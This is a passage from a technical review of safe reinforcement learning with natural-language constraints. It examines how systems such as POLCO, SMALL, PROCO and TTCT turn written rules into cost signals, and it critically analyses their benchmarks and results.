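None of the results have error bars, which would show how much the scores vary from one training run to the next. Yang and colleagues marked error bars as not applicable in their 2020 reproducibility checklist. The gap between POLCO and constraint fusion may be large enough to trust without them, but an average difference of 2.22% could easily be chance.

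### Adding maps to combine rules

POLCO trains with one rule per episode, but Yang and colleagues also tested it with several unseen sentences at once. The interpreter produced a map for each sentence, and the researchers added the maps together. The reward was the same as in training, and this time the policy was not trained further. POLCO again earned more reward with fewer violations than its competitors. According to the researchers, existing methods need to retrain the policy for every combination of rules.

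Adding maps works well for rules that forbid different blocks outright. Suppose the agent must stay off both lava and water, and can see 3 by 3 cells:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum marks every forbidden cell, so an agent that avoids the marked cells obeys both rules. If both rules forbid the same cell, the sum there is 2, a value that never occurred in the policy's training. Taking the larger of the two values instead of adding them would avoid this.

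Rules that allow some visits are harder to combine. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average costs under two rules with budgets $H_1$ and $H_2$, then obeying both rules guarantees that

$$J_1+J_2\le H_1+H_2$$

Keeping the total cost within the combined budget guarantees that the agent follows both rules when both budgets are zero, because costs are never negative. This isn't true for larger budgets. If the agent may step on lava twice and on water four times, three steps on lava and one on water stay within the combined budget of six but break the lava rule. Limiting the total to the stricter budget of two would forbid one step on lava and two on water, which both rules allow.

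The agent therefore needs a separate count for each rule, which the budget mask can hold if the rules are about different blocks. Two rules about the same block are still a problem. If one person allows two steps on lava and another allows four, the agent can take at most two to obey both. Adding the budget masks would give −2 − 4 = −6, as if six steps were left. After three steps, the sum would be (3 − 2) + (3 − 4) = 0, as if the agent had just used up its allowance, although it has already broken the stricter rule. Taking the larger value works here too, since it starts at −2 and reaches +1 after the third step.

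The paper doesn't describe how the test handled budgets. Its charts group results by rule type and by a single budget value, so the combined rules were apparently of the same type and had equal budgets.

Sequential rules pose a different problem because a map shows only what is forbidden now. Suppose one rule forbids water after grass and another forbids lava after grass. The agent crosses water and comes to a patch of grass with lava on its other sides. With only the water rule, it could leave the grass across the lava, and with only the lava rule, it could go back through the water. With both rules, it can't leave the grass without breaking one. Yet both maps, and therefore their sum, are empty just before the agent steps onto the grass.

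The policy in Quint and colleagues' system receives the automaton's state, so it can learn that water is still allowed but that touching grass will change this. POLCO's policy never receives the constraint sentence, so it can't tell from an empty map whether a rule has yet to be triggered or no hazard is in view. This limits the policy even with a single sequential rule, and each added rule creates more triggers that it could set off unknowingly.

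Addition also can't express an exception, because it never removes a mark. One example in the 2020 version of the paper is "Grass will surround your boots and protect you from dangerous lava." Someone who heard this after "Stay off the lava" would probably conclude that lava is safe once the agent has touched grass. The summed map would wrongly keep the lava forbidden for the whole episode, though this error is on the side of caution.

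### Rules that no one held back

The best evidence for separating rule interpretation from the policy comes from the experiment that reversed the key's value. The most rewarding route changed, and the policy learned a new one while the same interpreter, with no new labels, continued to identify what the policy should avoid. It is less certain how much of POLCO's lead comes from this separation, but the result supports reusing a trained interpreter when the task changes and the rules stay the same.

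A stricter test would hold back a whole rule. For example, the researchers could have removed from the training set every sentence that set a limit of three on lava, while keeping limits of three on water and grass and all other limits on lava. Success would show that the interpreter had learned "three" and "lava" as separate ideas it could combine. With a random split of the sentences, an interpreter can also do well by matching each new sentence to similar training sentences about the same rule.

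A new hazard would be even harder, because the interpreter learns words only from its training sentences. If "ice" does not appear in them, the interpreter has not learned to connect the word with a cell of ice, or even with "water" or "slippery".

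## What changed when pretrained language models took over the reading?

Unlike POLCO's interpreter, a pretrained language model represents "ice", "frozen" and "slippery" as related before anyone gives it a safety rule, because it was trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. Researchers have used such models to get a cost in three ways: comparing the rule with a description of what the agent did, asking a model whether the agent broke the rule, or having a model write the cost function as a program. The first two happen at every step, while the program is written once, before the policy trains.

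### Comparing the rule with the step

Lou and colleagues built their cost labeler from two pretrained models and a hand-written program. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-3.5, a text-generating model from OpenAI, condenses the rule into a short statement of what it forbids.
2. A sentence encoder, a small relative of BERT, turns the condensed rule into an embedding.
3. A descriptor, which is a program with ready-made sentence templates, puts the agent's observation and action into words. The same encoder embeds this description.
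4. The labeler computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and compares it with a threshold to set the cost.

The threshold was 0.4 on a version of the HazardWorld grid and 0.55 in SafetyGoal, a simulated task in which a robot drives to goals among poisonous, burning, radioactive and biological hazards.

A rule from a later system shows the purpose of the condensing stage. In *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an agent has "magic shoes to walk on lava and meadow" but cannot swim. GPT-3.5 might condense this to "Do not walk on water". Suppose the encoder then gives a similarity of 0.78 for "the agent is on water", 0.49 for "the agent is next to water" and 0.33 for "the agent is on lava". With a threshold of 0.4, the labeler correctly flags the agent on water and ignores the lava, but it also flags the agent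 next to water, which the rule allows. A threshold of 0.55 would remove this false alarm but miss a real violation whose description scored 0.5.

The right threshold depends on the encoder, the templates and the rules, so it may need to change in a new environment. Choosing it by precision and recall requires a sample of steps with true labels.

### Why "do not" doesn't get in the way

Lou and colleagues reason that if an observation is close in meaning to the constraint, the agent has very likely done something undesired. For example, "the agent is on water" describes a violation of "Do not walk on water". The encoder rates the two sentences as similar because its similarity depends mostly on what sentences are about, and both are about walking on water.

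This only works if the words "do not" make little difference to the embedding. But then "You may walk on water" would also match "the agent is on water", so the condensing stage has to remove every permission. For example, the magic-shoes rule mentions lava and meadow, which are allowed, and never mentions water. Without condensing, the closest match might well be "the agent is on lava".

Rules that state a requirement are harder still. The best match for "stay on the grass" is "the agent is on grass", so the labeler would penalize the agent for obeying. Rewriting the rule as "do not leave the grass" wouldn't help, because the sentence is still about grass. GPT-3.5 would have to name what lies outside the grass, which it can't know from the rule alone.

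Lou and colleagues measured the effect of condensing the rules in a grid layout called longpath, where lava covers everything except one winding path. With GPT-3.5 condensing the rules, the trained policy broke them 3.2 times per episode on average. When the encoder received the original wording, the policy broke them 6.8 times on average and earned about the same reward.

### What the descriptor supplies

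The encoder receives a sentence such as "the agent is on lava" instead of the grid. The descriptor can produce that sentence only if its code has already detected lava under the agent. A hand-written cost function for "stay off the lava" would make the same check.

The descriptor still saves work, because one program works for every rule in an environment, whereas each rule would need its own cost function. But the descriptor's author must decide in advance which facts to include. If the templates describe the ground under the agent but not what it is carrying, no language model can detect a violation of "stay off the lava while you are carrying the key".

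Templates can also contain part of the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' grid environment, the description of an agent on lava, water or grass ends with "Hazard detected!", regardless of which of the three the rule forbids. This remark is wrong whenever an agent wearing magic shoes walks on lava.

Lou and colleagues mention that a captioning model, which describes images in words, could replace the templates. A text-based environment needs neither, because its observations are already in words. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) uses such an environment for a proof of concept in which the system infers the written constraint from demonstrations, instead of receiving it from a person as usual.

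### How good were the labels?

Before using the encoder, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of condensed rules. Each pair had a target $Y$ of 1 if both rules forbade the same thing and 0 if they didn't. The encoder learned by minimizing a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\big(Y_i-\cos(a_i,b_i)\big)^2$$

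Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings of the two rules in pair $i$. If "do not walk on water" and "do not walk on lava" start with a similarity of 0.7, the pair contributes $0.5\times0.7^2=0.245$, and training lowers the similarity toward 0. The researchers used ten rounds of 128 pairs.

On the grid with randomly scattered hazards, fine-tuning raised recall from 86.6% to 98.0% and precision from 87.4% to 89.8%. The F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, rose from 87.0% to 93.7%. For every 100 real violations, the fine-tuned labeler missed 2 instead of 13, while false alarms stayed at 11 or 12. The total number of flags was closer to the true 100 before fine-tuning, at 99 instead of 109, because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. A Lagrange multiplier is adjusted using that total, so it would not have reflected the improvement.

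These errors are unlikely to be random, because the same rule and description always give the same similarity and therefore the same cost. A labeler with 98% recall could reliably catch nearly every kind of violation but miss one rare combination of rule and description whenever it occurs.

Lou and colleagues write that their method needs no ground-truth cost at any stage of training or evaluation. Nobody has to write a cost function for each rule, but someone has to know which rules forbid the same thing to set the fine-tuning targets, and someone has to write the descriptor. That knowledge and the descriptor together supply much of what a cost function would contain.

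The rules are also simpler than those in the original HazardWorld. Each environment has 20 sentences, and each sentence forbids one kind of hazard outright. The grid has three hazards, so the labeler has to distinguish three meanings, while HazardWorld's budgetary rules alone had 18. The wording became freer, but the rules no longer cover visit limits, minimum distances or the order of events.

### Better labels more than better obedience

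The system uses the encoder's embeddings to produce the costs, and also gives the rule's embedding to the policy so that it can act differently under different rules. Lou and colleagues separated these two uses by replacing the pretrained encoder with an LSTM, the kind of network that POLCO used. The LSTM started with no knowledge of language, so they trained it on pairs of rules with the same contrastive loss.

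The policy with the LSTM performed very well when the simulator supplied true costs. When the costs came from comparing the LSTM's own embeddings, the labels were poor and training collapsed. The policy with the pretrained encoder worked with both sources of costs.

The difference makes sense because the two uses require different things of the embeddings. A policy that trains on true costs only needs different rules to have different embeddings. If one embedding always comes with penalties on lava and another with penalties on water, the policy can learn what each stands for by trial and error, as it could with an arbitrary code for each rule. Using embeddings to produce a cost requires the rule's embedding to lie close to the embedding of a sentence about the agent. The LSTM had trained only on pairs of rules, so it had no basis for placing "the agent is on water" near "do not walk on water".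 Training on ordinary text had given the pretrained encoder that basis.

So pretraining helped with labeling more than with obeying, at least for sentences the policy was trained on. A pretrained encoder might also help the policy with an unfamiliar sentence, since it would probably place that sentence near a familiar one with the same meaning. Testing this would require sentences held out from training.

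The researchers trained the policies by combining a Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each policy update small. They compared this method with PPO alone, which ignores costs, and with methods that received true costs. Across two grid layouts and three robot tasks, the policies trained on predicted costs were about as safe as those trained on true costs. In some tasks they were safer, apparently because false alarms made them cautious.

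### Asking the model directly

A seemingly simpler method is to show a language model the rule and the description and ask whether the agent has broken the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this on the longpath layout, using the answers as costs. GPT-3.5 did worst on every measure, with the lowest reward, the most violations and poor labels. GPT-4 had much higher recall, and the policy trained on its answers gradually learned to earn high rewards, but it still did worse than the policy trained by comparing embeddings. GPT-3.5 was evidently more useful for condensing rules than for judging whether the agent had broken them.

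Those results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence of how a current model would answer the same question. The question isn't hard. The grid templates of Wang and colleagues allow about eight descriptions: the agent is on a safe cell, on one of three hazards, next to one of three hazards, or next to a ball. Combined with the 83 rules they list for that grid, these give about 664 possible questions. A developer could ask a strong model each question once, store the answers and even check them by hand before training.

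The questions in a richer environment can no longer all be listed, and newer tests give an idea of how well models answer them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on ASIMOV-2.0, a set of physical-danger benchmarks. The best models scored 74% and 66% on two of its measures. Most of the smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, were substantially weaker. Their weakness matters for a cost labeler because a policy may train for millions of steps, and a small model is the affordable choice for answering a question at each one.

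In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro also estimated the last moment when someone could still intervene, and was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot that chooses ten actions a second would take seven or eight actions in that time, so a labeler with the same error could penalize the wrong one even if it identified the danger correctly.

Results also depend on the kind of rule. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) prompted eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to find rule violations in images from four areas: food safety, construction sites, online platforms and advertising. The Gemini models had the best recall in all four. Most of the others were competitive on construction safety but missed far more violations in platform content. A model that labels one rule well may therefore need retesting on another. Neither of these studies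 trained an agent on the models' answers.

### Several agents and a list of riddles

Wang and colleagues combined comparing with asking. Their system, SMALL, trains several agents that share a reward, and a typical rule forbids both a hazard and collisions between agents. As in the earlier system, GPT-3.5 condenses the rule and a fine-tuned encoder compares it with a description of each agent's situation. Then Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, receives the rule and the description and answers yes or no to whether the agent has broken the rule. The cost for agent $i$ at step $t$ is

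$$\hat c_t^{\,i}=v_t^{\,i}\cdot\cos\big(E_l,\,E_{o,t}^{\,i}\big)$$

where $v_t^{\,i}$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", $E_l$ is the embedding of the rule and $E_{o,t}^{\,i}$ is the embedding of the description. A "yes" with a similarity of 0.6 costs 0.6, and a "no" costs nothing. The total is therefore no longer a count of violations. Ten violations at 0.6 each add up to 6, so a budget of six would allow all ten.

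To test SMALL, the researchers created LaMaSafe, a benchmark with a grid version and a robot version. They removed one part of the system at a time with two four-legged robots on an easy layout:

| Version of SMALL | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.62 ± 2.13 | 5.82 ± 4.24 |
| Encoder not fine-tuned | 6.33 ± 3.42 | 10.45 ± 3.94 |
| No decoder language model | 12.50 ± 2.50 | 10.75 ± 3.65 |
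| Full text observations instead of short descriptions | 7.89 ± 3.10 | 9.62 ± 4.01 |
| Similarity alone, without the yes-or-no answer | 5.12 ± 1.46 | 4.78 ± 1.07 |

Removing the yes-or-no answer gave the lowest cost but cut the reward by more than half. Without that answer, nothing sets the cost of a harmless step to zero. If each harmless step has a similarity of 0.3, an episode of 1,000 such steps has a total cost of 300, which gives the agents a strong incentive to be too cautious. Lou and colleagues avoided this with a threshold, so the result shows that the similarity needs some kind of cutoff, but not necessarily a second language model. The results also varied widely. The complete system's cost had a spread of 4.24 around an average of 5.82, so its advantage over the versions with costs near 10 is less certain than the averages suggest.

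In the main tests, SMALL had far fewer violations and a slightly lower reward than two multi-agent versions of PPO. The PPO agents received the rule's embedding but no costs, so their training did not penalize breaking the rule. Agents trained on true costs are a more informative comparison. With four robots on a hard layout, most versions of SMALL did about as well as those agents or slightly worse.

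The sentences in LaMaSafe test reading less well than they appear to. All 83 rules listed for the grid forbid water, allow lava and grass, and warn against collisions. One of the two grid layouts consists of lava with a single safe path for each agent. Wang and colleagues explain that this layout is difficult when the rule forbids lava, but none of the listed rules does. The layout has no water, so agents could break the listed rules there only by colliding.

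The robot version has 86 rules, all meaning that the robots should avoid blue circles and each other. The first 50 are plain, and the other 36 are riddles, such as "Keep away from the mirrors of the heavens" and "Do not walk where the sky sleeps". A labeler could do well either by recognizing that the riddles refer to blue circles or by ignoring the sentence and flagging every blue circle. To distinguish these two approaches, the benchmark would need some riddles with a different answer.

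### Having the model write the cost function

A language model can also write the cost function in code, which used to be a programmer's job. The idea came from work on rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes NVIDIA's Eureka, in which GPT-4 receives the source code of an environment and writes a reward function in Python. After a policy has trained on that function, GPT-4 receives a summary of the training and writes a better function. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most tasks.

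Researchers in neighboring fields have since done the same for prohibitions. *Don't Do That!* (2025) uses a model to turn an instruction such as "Avoid the fireplace's heat dissipation zone" into a function that returns true for every forbidden point in space, and a path planner then avoids those points. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a model writes barrier functions, which mark the boundary between safe and unsafe states, to keep a simulated car in its lane. Neither method uses the code as a cost for reinforcement learning.

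Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present PROCO in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. The system is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded data without any trial and error of its own. The recordings contain no violations, because people collecting data with a real robot stop it before it hits something. If a robot moves too fast toward a wall and someone stops it in time, the recording contains no crash, and a policy trained on it can mistake the robot's speed for acceptable behavior.

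The model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main example, receives descriptions of the rule and of the numbers in the robot's observation. It must write a function, `get_cost`, that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The prompt includes an instruction to make the function stricter than the rule, so that near misses also count as unsafe.

Xue and colleagues then check the function on data. It should flag all of 100 unsafe samples kept for this purpose, and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, the model is told the percentages and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 meters from hazards and avoid touching pillars. Its radar gives a reading of $r=(3-d)/3$ for an object $d$ meters away, so a hazard at 0.3 meters reads 0.9. The model wrote three versions:

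| Version | Hazard counts as unsafe within | Pillar counts as unsafe within | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

The check can also reveal a problem that isn't clear from the rule's wording. In a task with a speed limit, the observation gives the robot's speed only at the end of each step, when it may already have slowed down. A function with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples and one with a 10% margin caught 99, so the model widened the margin to 15%.

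### Why the function is stricter than the rule

PROCO deliberately produces false alarms, which a cost labeler normally tries to avoid. The reason lies in how it finds the states from which a violation has become unavoidable. It trains several models of the robot's movement on the recordings and uses them to predict what would happen next. It then learns a danger value for each state $s$ and action $a$:

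$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'}\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here $h(s)$ is 1 if `get_cost` flags the state and −1 if it doesn't. The minimum represents the agent choosing the safest next action $a'$, and the maximum over $s'$ represents the worst of the predicted next states. A positive value means a violation is coming whatever the agent does.

The discount factor weakens this warning with distance. For a state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation, the value is $-1+2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.8 one step before, 0.06 six steps before and −0.04 seven steps before, so at seven steps a doomed state looks safe. A discount factor closer to 1 extends the warning, but the movement models' errors build up with every predicted step. A stricter cost function helps with both problems because it expands the flagged zone, so a doomed state is fewer steps away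 from it. Xue and colleagues settled on predicting only one step ahead. Predicting five steps raised the average cost score from 0.60 to 4.41.

Researchers tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks by adding it to three existing offline methods. The best combination used FISOR, which maximizes reward where it estimates that safety is achievable and minimizes violations elsewhere. Trained on recordings without violations, FISOR without PROCO met the safety standard in none of the tasks and had an average cost score of 10.70. With PROCO, it met the standard in 15 tasks and averaged 0.60. A score of 1 still counts as safe, although it corresponds to a cost of 10 per episode and the formal problem allows no violations.

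The reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 is the highest. Not all of this drop is a loss, because FISOR earned some of its 0.50 by breaking the rules. But in six tasks the safer agent scored 0.03 or less, which suggests that it had learned to avoid breaking the rules without learning much of the task.

The method needed both the prompt's request for a stricter function and the feedback from the data. The average cost score rose to 1.51 without the request and to 1.45 without the feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as o4-mini, at 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 scored 0.97. Telling the model that it was an expert Python coder made little difference.

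Writing the function also takes little time. Ten rounds took about 12 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for training the policy. Because the function is written only once, the agent never has to wait for a language model while it acts. A person can read the finished code and see that a hazard counts as unsafe within 0.45 meters, but can't work out such a rule from a similarity score of 0.49.

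The hand-written part has moved again, this time into the prompt. Someone has to explain which 16 numbers are the hazard radar and how a reading relates to a distance, because the rule's limit is in meters. A household user could not write that explanation, but a manufacturer could write it once for each robot. Xue and colleagues add that the method fails if the observation lacks something the rule depends on. Their `get_cost` function receives a single observation, so it could not apply "no water after grass" unless the observation recorded that the agent had been on grass.

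## How can a rule about a sequence of events become a cost at each step?

Most of the language-based cost labelers use only information about the agent's current step. Lou and colleagues compare the rule with a description of a single step. Wang and colleagues also use only the current observation in the 2026 version of SMALL, although they give "keep left unless overtaking" as a typical traffic rule. Whether a car is overtaking depends partly on where it was a few seconds earlier. Similarly, under the rule "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", stepping onto lava is forbidden only if the agent has already touched grass, and the current observation doesn't show whether it has.

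In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a labeler for such rules, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT). A trajectory is the record of what the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. POLCO also kept such a record, but only in the LSTM of its interpreter for sequential rules, while TTCT uses one model for every type of rule. TTCT also addresses the problem that a cost given only when the agent breaks a rule doesn't show which earlier steps led to the violation.

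### Twenty health points

One of the paper's rules gives the agent 20 health points. A step on lava takes away 3 points, a step on grass takes away 2, a step on water restores 1, and the agent must not die. Suppose the agent takes four steps on lava and then three on grass. It has $20-4\times3-3\times2=2$ points left, so the next step on grass is fatal. Here are three ways to label those eight steps, with illustrative spread costs of 0.05 for each point lost before the fatal step:

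| Steps | Health left after each | Hazard label | True cost | Spread cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, lava | 17, 14, 11, 8 | 1 each | 0 each | 0.15 each |
| 5 to 7, grass | 6, 4, 2 | 1 each | 0 each | 0.10 each |
| 8, grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A labeler that looks at one step at a time can flag lava and grass, but it can't distinguish the fatal step on grass from the three before it. Counting the flags doesn't help, because seven steps on lava kill the agent while seven on grass leave it with 6 points. The flags also leave out the effect of water, though one step on water before step 8 would have saved the agent.

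The true cost is correct at every step, but it is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. From this episode, the agent learns that the last step on grass was bad, although the lava did twice as much damage as the earlier grass. Working out how much each step contributed to a later outcome is called credit assignment. Spread costs give the agent this information immediately by marking lava as worse than grass, and both as risky, well before the agent is close to death.

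Many methods in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning partly address this problem by training a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the agent's current state. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out that such a critic can propagate the cost of an observed collision back to the states before it. But this takes many episodes to learn when nearly all the training examples have zero cost. For the health-points rule, the critic also needs information about how much health is left.

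### Matching a trajectory with the rules it breaks

TTCT turns the rule and the trajectory into embeddings of 512 numbers each. BERT encodes the rule as $L$. A causal transformer encodes the trajectory. Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and "causal" means that the embedding of each step can draw only on that step and earlier ones. The encoder therefore gives an embedding $H_t$ for every step $t$, which summarizes the trajectory up to that point. The score is

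$$s_t=k\,\cos(H_t,L)$$

where $k$ is a learned scale. A high score should mean that the agent has broken the rule by step $t$.

Each training example pairs a rule with a trajectory that ends at step $T$, when the agent first breaks that rule. A contrastive loss compares every trajectory in a batch with every rule. It first converts the scores of trajectory $i$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

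Here $s_{ij}$ is the final score of trajectory $i$ with rule $j$. An agent that crosses water and then touches lava breaks both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". If its scores with these rules are 3 and 3, and its score with a rule about grass is 0, the shares are 49%, 49% and 2%. The target shares are higher for the two broken rules than for the third. The loss measures the gap between actual and target shares, and does the same from each rule's side, across the trajectories:

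$$L_{MC}=\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p^{\tau\to y},q^{\tau\to y})+\mathrm{KL}(p^{y\to\tau},q^{y\to\tau})\Big)$$

Here, $\tau$ stands for trajectories, $y$ for rules, and $q$ for the target shares. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

This loss uses only the last embedding of each trajectory, so it doesn't teach the encoder when the violation happened. A within-trajectory loss does. It converts the scores of the steps in one trajectory into shares $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and favors a large share for the last step:

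$$L_{WT}=-\frac1T\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t)+\log p_T\Big)$$

Suppose the rule forbids lava after grass, and an agent goes from grass to plain floor to lava. If all three steps have the same score, each step's share is a third and the loss is 0.64. With scores of 1, 1 and 3, the shares are 11%, 11% and 79%, and the loss falls to 0.15.

### Spreading a cost over the earlier steps

A second component assigns a cost to every step before the violation. It scales each $H_t$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the score $s_t$, which gives $H_t^*$. A small network $F_c$ turns $H_t^*$ and the rule's embedding into a cost, while another network, $F_e$, predicts a total for the episode from the rule alone:

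$$\hat c_t=\sigma\big(F_c(H_t^*,L)\big)\qquad \hat C=\sigma\big(F_e(L)\big)\qquad L_{CA}=\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t-\hat C\Big)^2$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss $L_{CA}$ updates only these two small networks, not the encoders.

Both sides of this loss are predictions, and neither is tied to a true cost. The loss would be close to zero if the networks spread the total evenly over all the steps, or if they made every cost and the total tiny. Any useful difference between lava and plain floor has to come from the embeddings and the scores, which the other two losses train. Dong and colleagues also suggest that steps that don't contribute to a violation should have small or even negative costs, but the formula can't produce a negative cost. The lowest cost $\sigma$ can give a health-restoring step on water is near zero.

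During policy training, TTCT computes the cost of each step by a rule with two cases:

$$\text{cost}_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t\ge\beta\\ \sigma\big(F_c(H_t^*,L)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\beta$ separates violations from everything else. The policy has its own copy of both encoders, which training adjusts lightly, while the copy that computes the costs stays frozen. So, unlike POLCO's policy network, the policy receives the rule itself and a summary of the whole trajectory so far.

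Dong and colleagues show how the cost is spread over the steps of three trajectories. When the rule allows at most eight touches of lava, the cost is near zero on plain floor and highest on the eighth touch, the last one allowed. When the rule forbids touching grass after lava, the cost is raised on the lava, and on plain floor it is small but rises as the agent approaches the grass.

The third trajectory comes from the health-points rule. Lava at steps 13 and 14 has a higher cost than grass at steps 3 to 5, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that TTCT recognizes lava as the greater danger. But costs also rise as the agent gets closer to death, so the later steps might have had higher costs whatever the agent was standing on. A better test would swap the lava and the grass while keeping the timing the same.

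### Accurate labels for sentences from a template

On trajectories paired with rules, TTCT's scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless pair 98% of the time. At the best threshold on the same curve, recall was 98% and precision was 81%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

Together with the reported accuracy of 98%, these figures imply that violations made up roughly 8% of the pairs and that TTCT wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. Precision per pair is a poor guide to how many episodes will be free of false alarms, because the test judged each pair once, whereas a policy in training gets a verdict at every step. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless 100-step episodes would contain at least one. The true figure is probably much lower, because a trajectory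 barely changes from one step to the next, so errors will tend to cluster.

A hand-written program, called a descriptor, generated the training sentences. It analyzed the trajectories of an agent moving at random and filled in templates to say which rules they broke. This produced more than 200 rules of four types: limits on touches, orders of events, distances, and arithmetic such as the health points. Templates are a weak test of free-form language, even though some of the wording is colorful (one rule warns that the agent's fate "hangs by a thread"). HazardWorld's crowdsourced sentences were a harder test.

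The descriptor also had to recognize each kind of violation, so TTCT, like the earlier labelers, still depends on hand-written code. A random agent also introduces bias, because it will rarely break rules that take a long or deliberate sequence of steps to break.

### Do learned costs beat true ones?

Dong and colleagues report that policies trained on TTCT's predicted costs broke the rules less often than policies trained on ground-truth costs. They tested both on a HazardWorld grid and a robot task, where every violation ended the episode. On the grid, agents trained using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier broke their rule in 28% of episodes with predicted costs and 61% with ground-truth costs, compared with 88% for agents trained without costs. The two agents trained with costs earned almost the same reward, 2.70 and 2.71.

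It would be odd if a labeler with 81% precision were a better judge of violations than the code that defines them. The difference is that the true cost was a single 1 at the moment of violation, while TTCT's costs covered every step. The comparison therefore mixes the accuracy of the labels with their density. Removing TTCT's spreading component separates the two, because what remains is a learned cost that is as sparse as the true one. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation:

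| Task and algorithm | True, sparse | Predicted, sparse | Predicted, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

CPPO-PID uses the steadier multiplier from Stooke and colleagues, and FOCOPS is another algorithm for CMDPs. Neither of the two sparse costs is clearly better. The predicted ones did better in four rows and worse in two, and the averages are 0.40 and 0.44. Spreading lowers the average to 0.24. Density therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the claimed advantage of learned costs over true ones is really an advantage of dense costs over sparse ones.

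In the robot experiments, the policies also learned little from the sparse true cost. PPO without any costs broke the rules in 32% of episodes, and two of the three algorithms that received true costs broke them more often.

A fair baseline for TTCT would be a true cost that is also dense. For the health-points rule, the code could easily assign a cost of 3 to lava, 2 to grass and −1 to water, with a budget that keeps the total below 20. An agent trained on those costs would learn from its first step on lava that lava has a high cost.

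Another reason to expect fewer violations with spread costs is that every step now has a cost, even in an episode where the agent obeys the rule throughout. If an agent breaks its rule in 20% of episodes and the spread costs add 0.3 to the average episode, the multiplier responds to a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.2, which makes the same budget much stricter. That may be good for safety, but the agent is then solving a different problem from the one the rule states, in which eight touches of lava have no cost and only the ninth is forbidden.

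### Spreading true labels instead

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread true labels without changing the problem. They had recordings of driving on a highway and of a robot arm reaching for targets. A supervisor, simulated by a program, had stopped each recording at the first unsafe moment, so the only label was a 1 at the end. An LSTM learned to predict from the start of an episode whether the supervisor would stop it. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction:

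$$\tilde c_t=\hat C(\tau_{0:t})-\hat C(\tau_{0:t-1})$$

The last step also receives whatever correction makes the total cost equal the true label. In the health-points example, suppose the predicted chance of death is 0.1 at the start, 0.4 after a step on lava, 0.3 after a step on water and 0.8 at the fatal step. The costs are then 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, and a correction of 0.2 on the last step brings the total to 1. The negative cost credits the step on water for lowering the predicted chance of death, which TTCT's formula can't do.

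The total cost of each episode is unchanged, so every policy has the same average cost as before. Gelo and colleagues prove that the same policies stay within the budget and that the best of them remains the same, however poor the LSTM's predictions are. Poor predictions only put the costs on the wrong steps. TTCT has no such guarantee because it adds the costs it spreads across steps to the cost of 1 for a violation.

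Gelo and colleagues report that policies trained on the spread labels had roughly one-fifth as many violations as policies trained on the raw ones, with no statistically significant loss of reward. This is the best evidence that spreading helps even when the underlying labels are true, though it comes from offline learning with one fixed rule and no language. The method also finds associations rather than causes. If lava in the recordings usually lies just beyond a strip of grass, the method may assign part of the cost to harmless steps on the grass.

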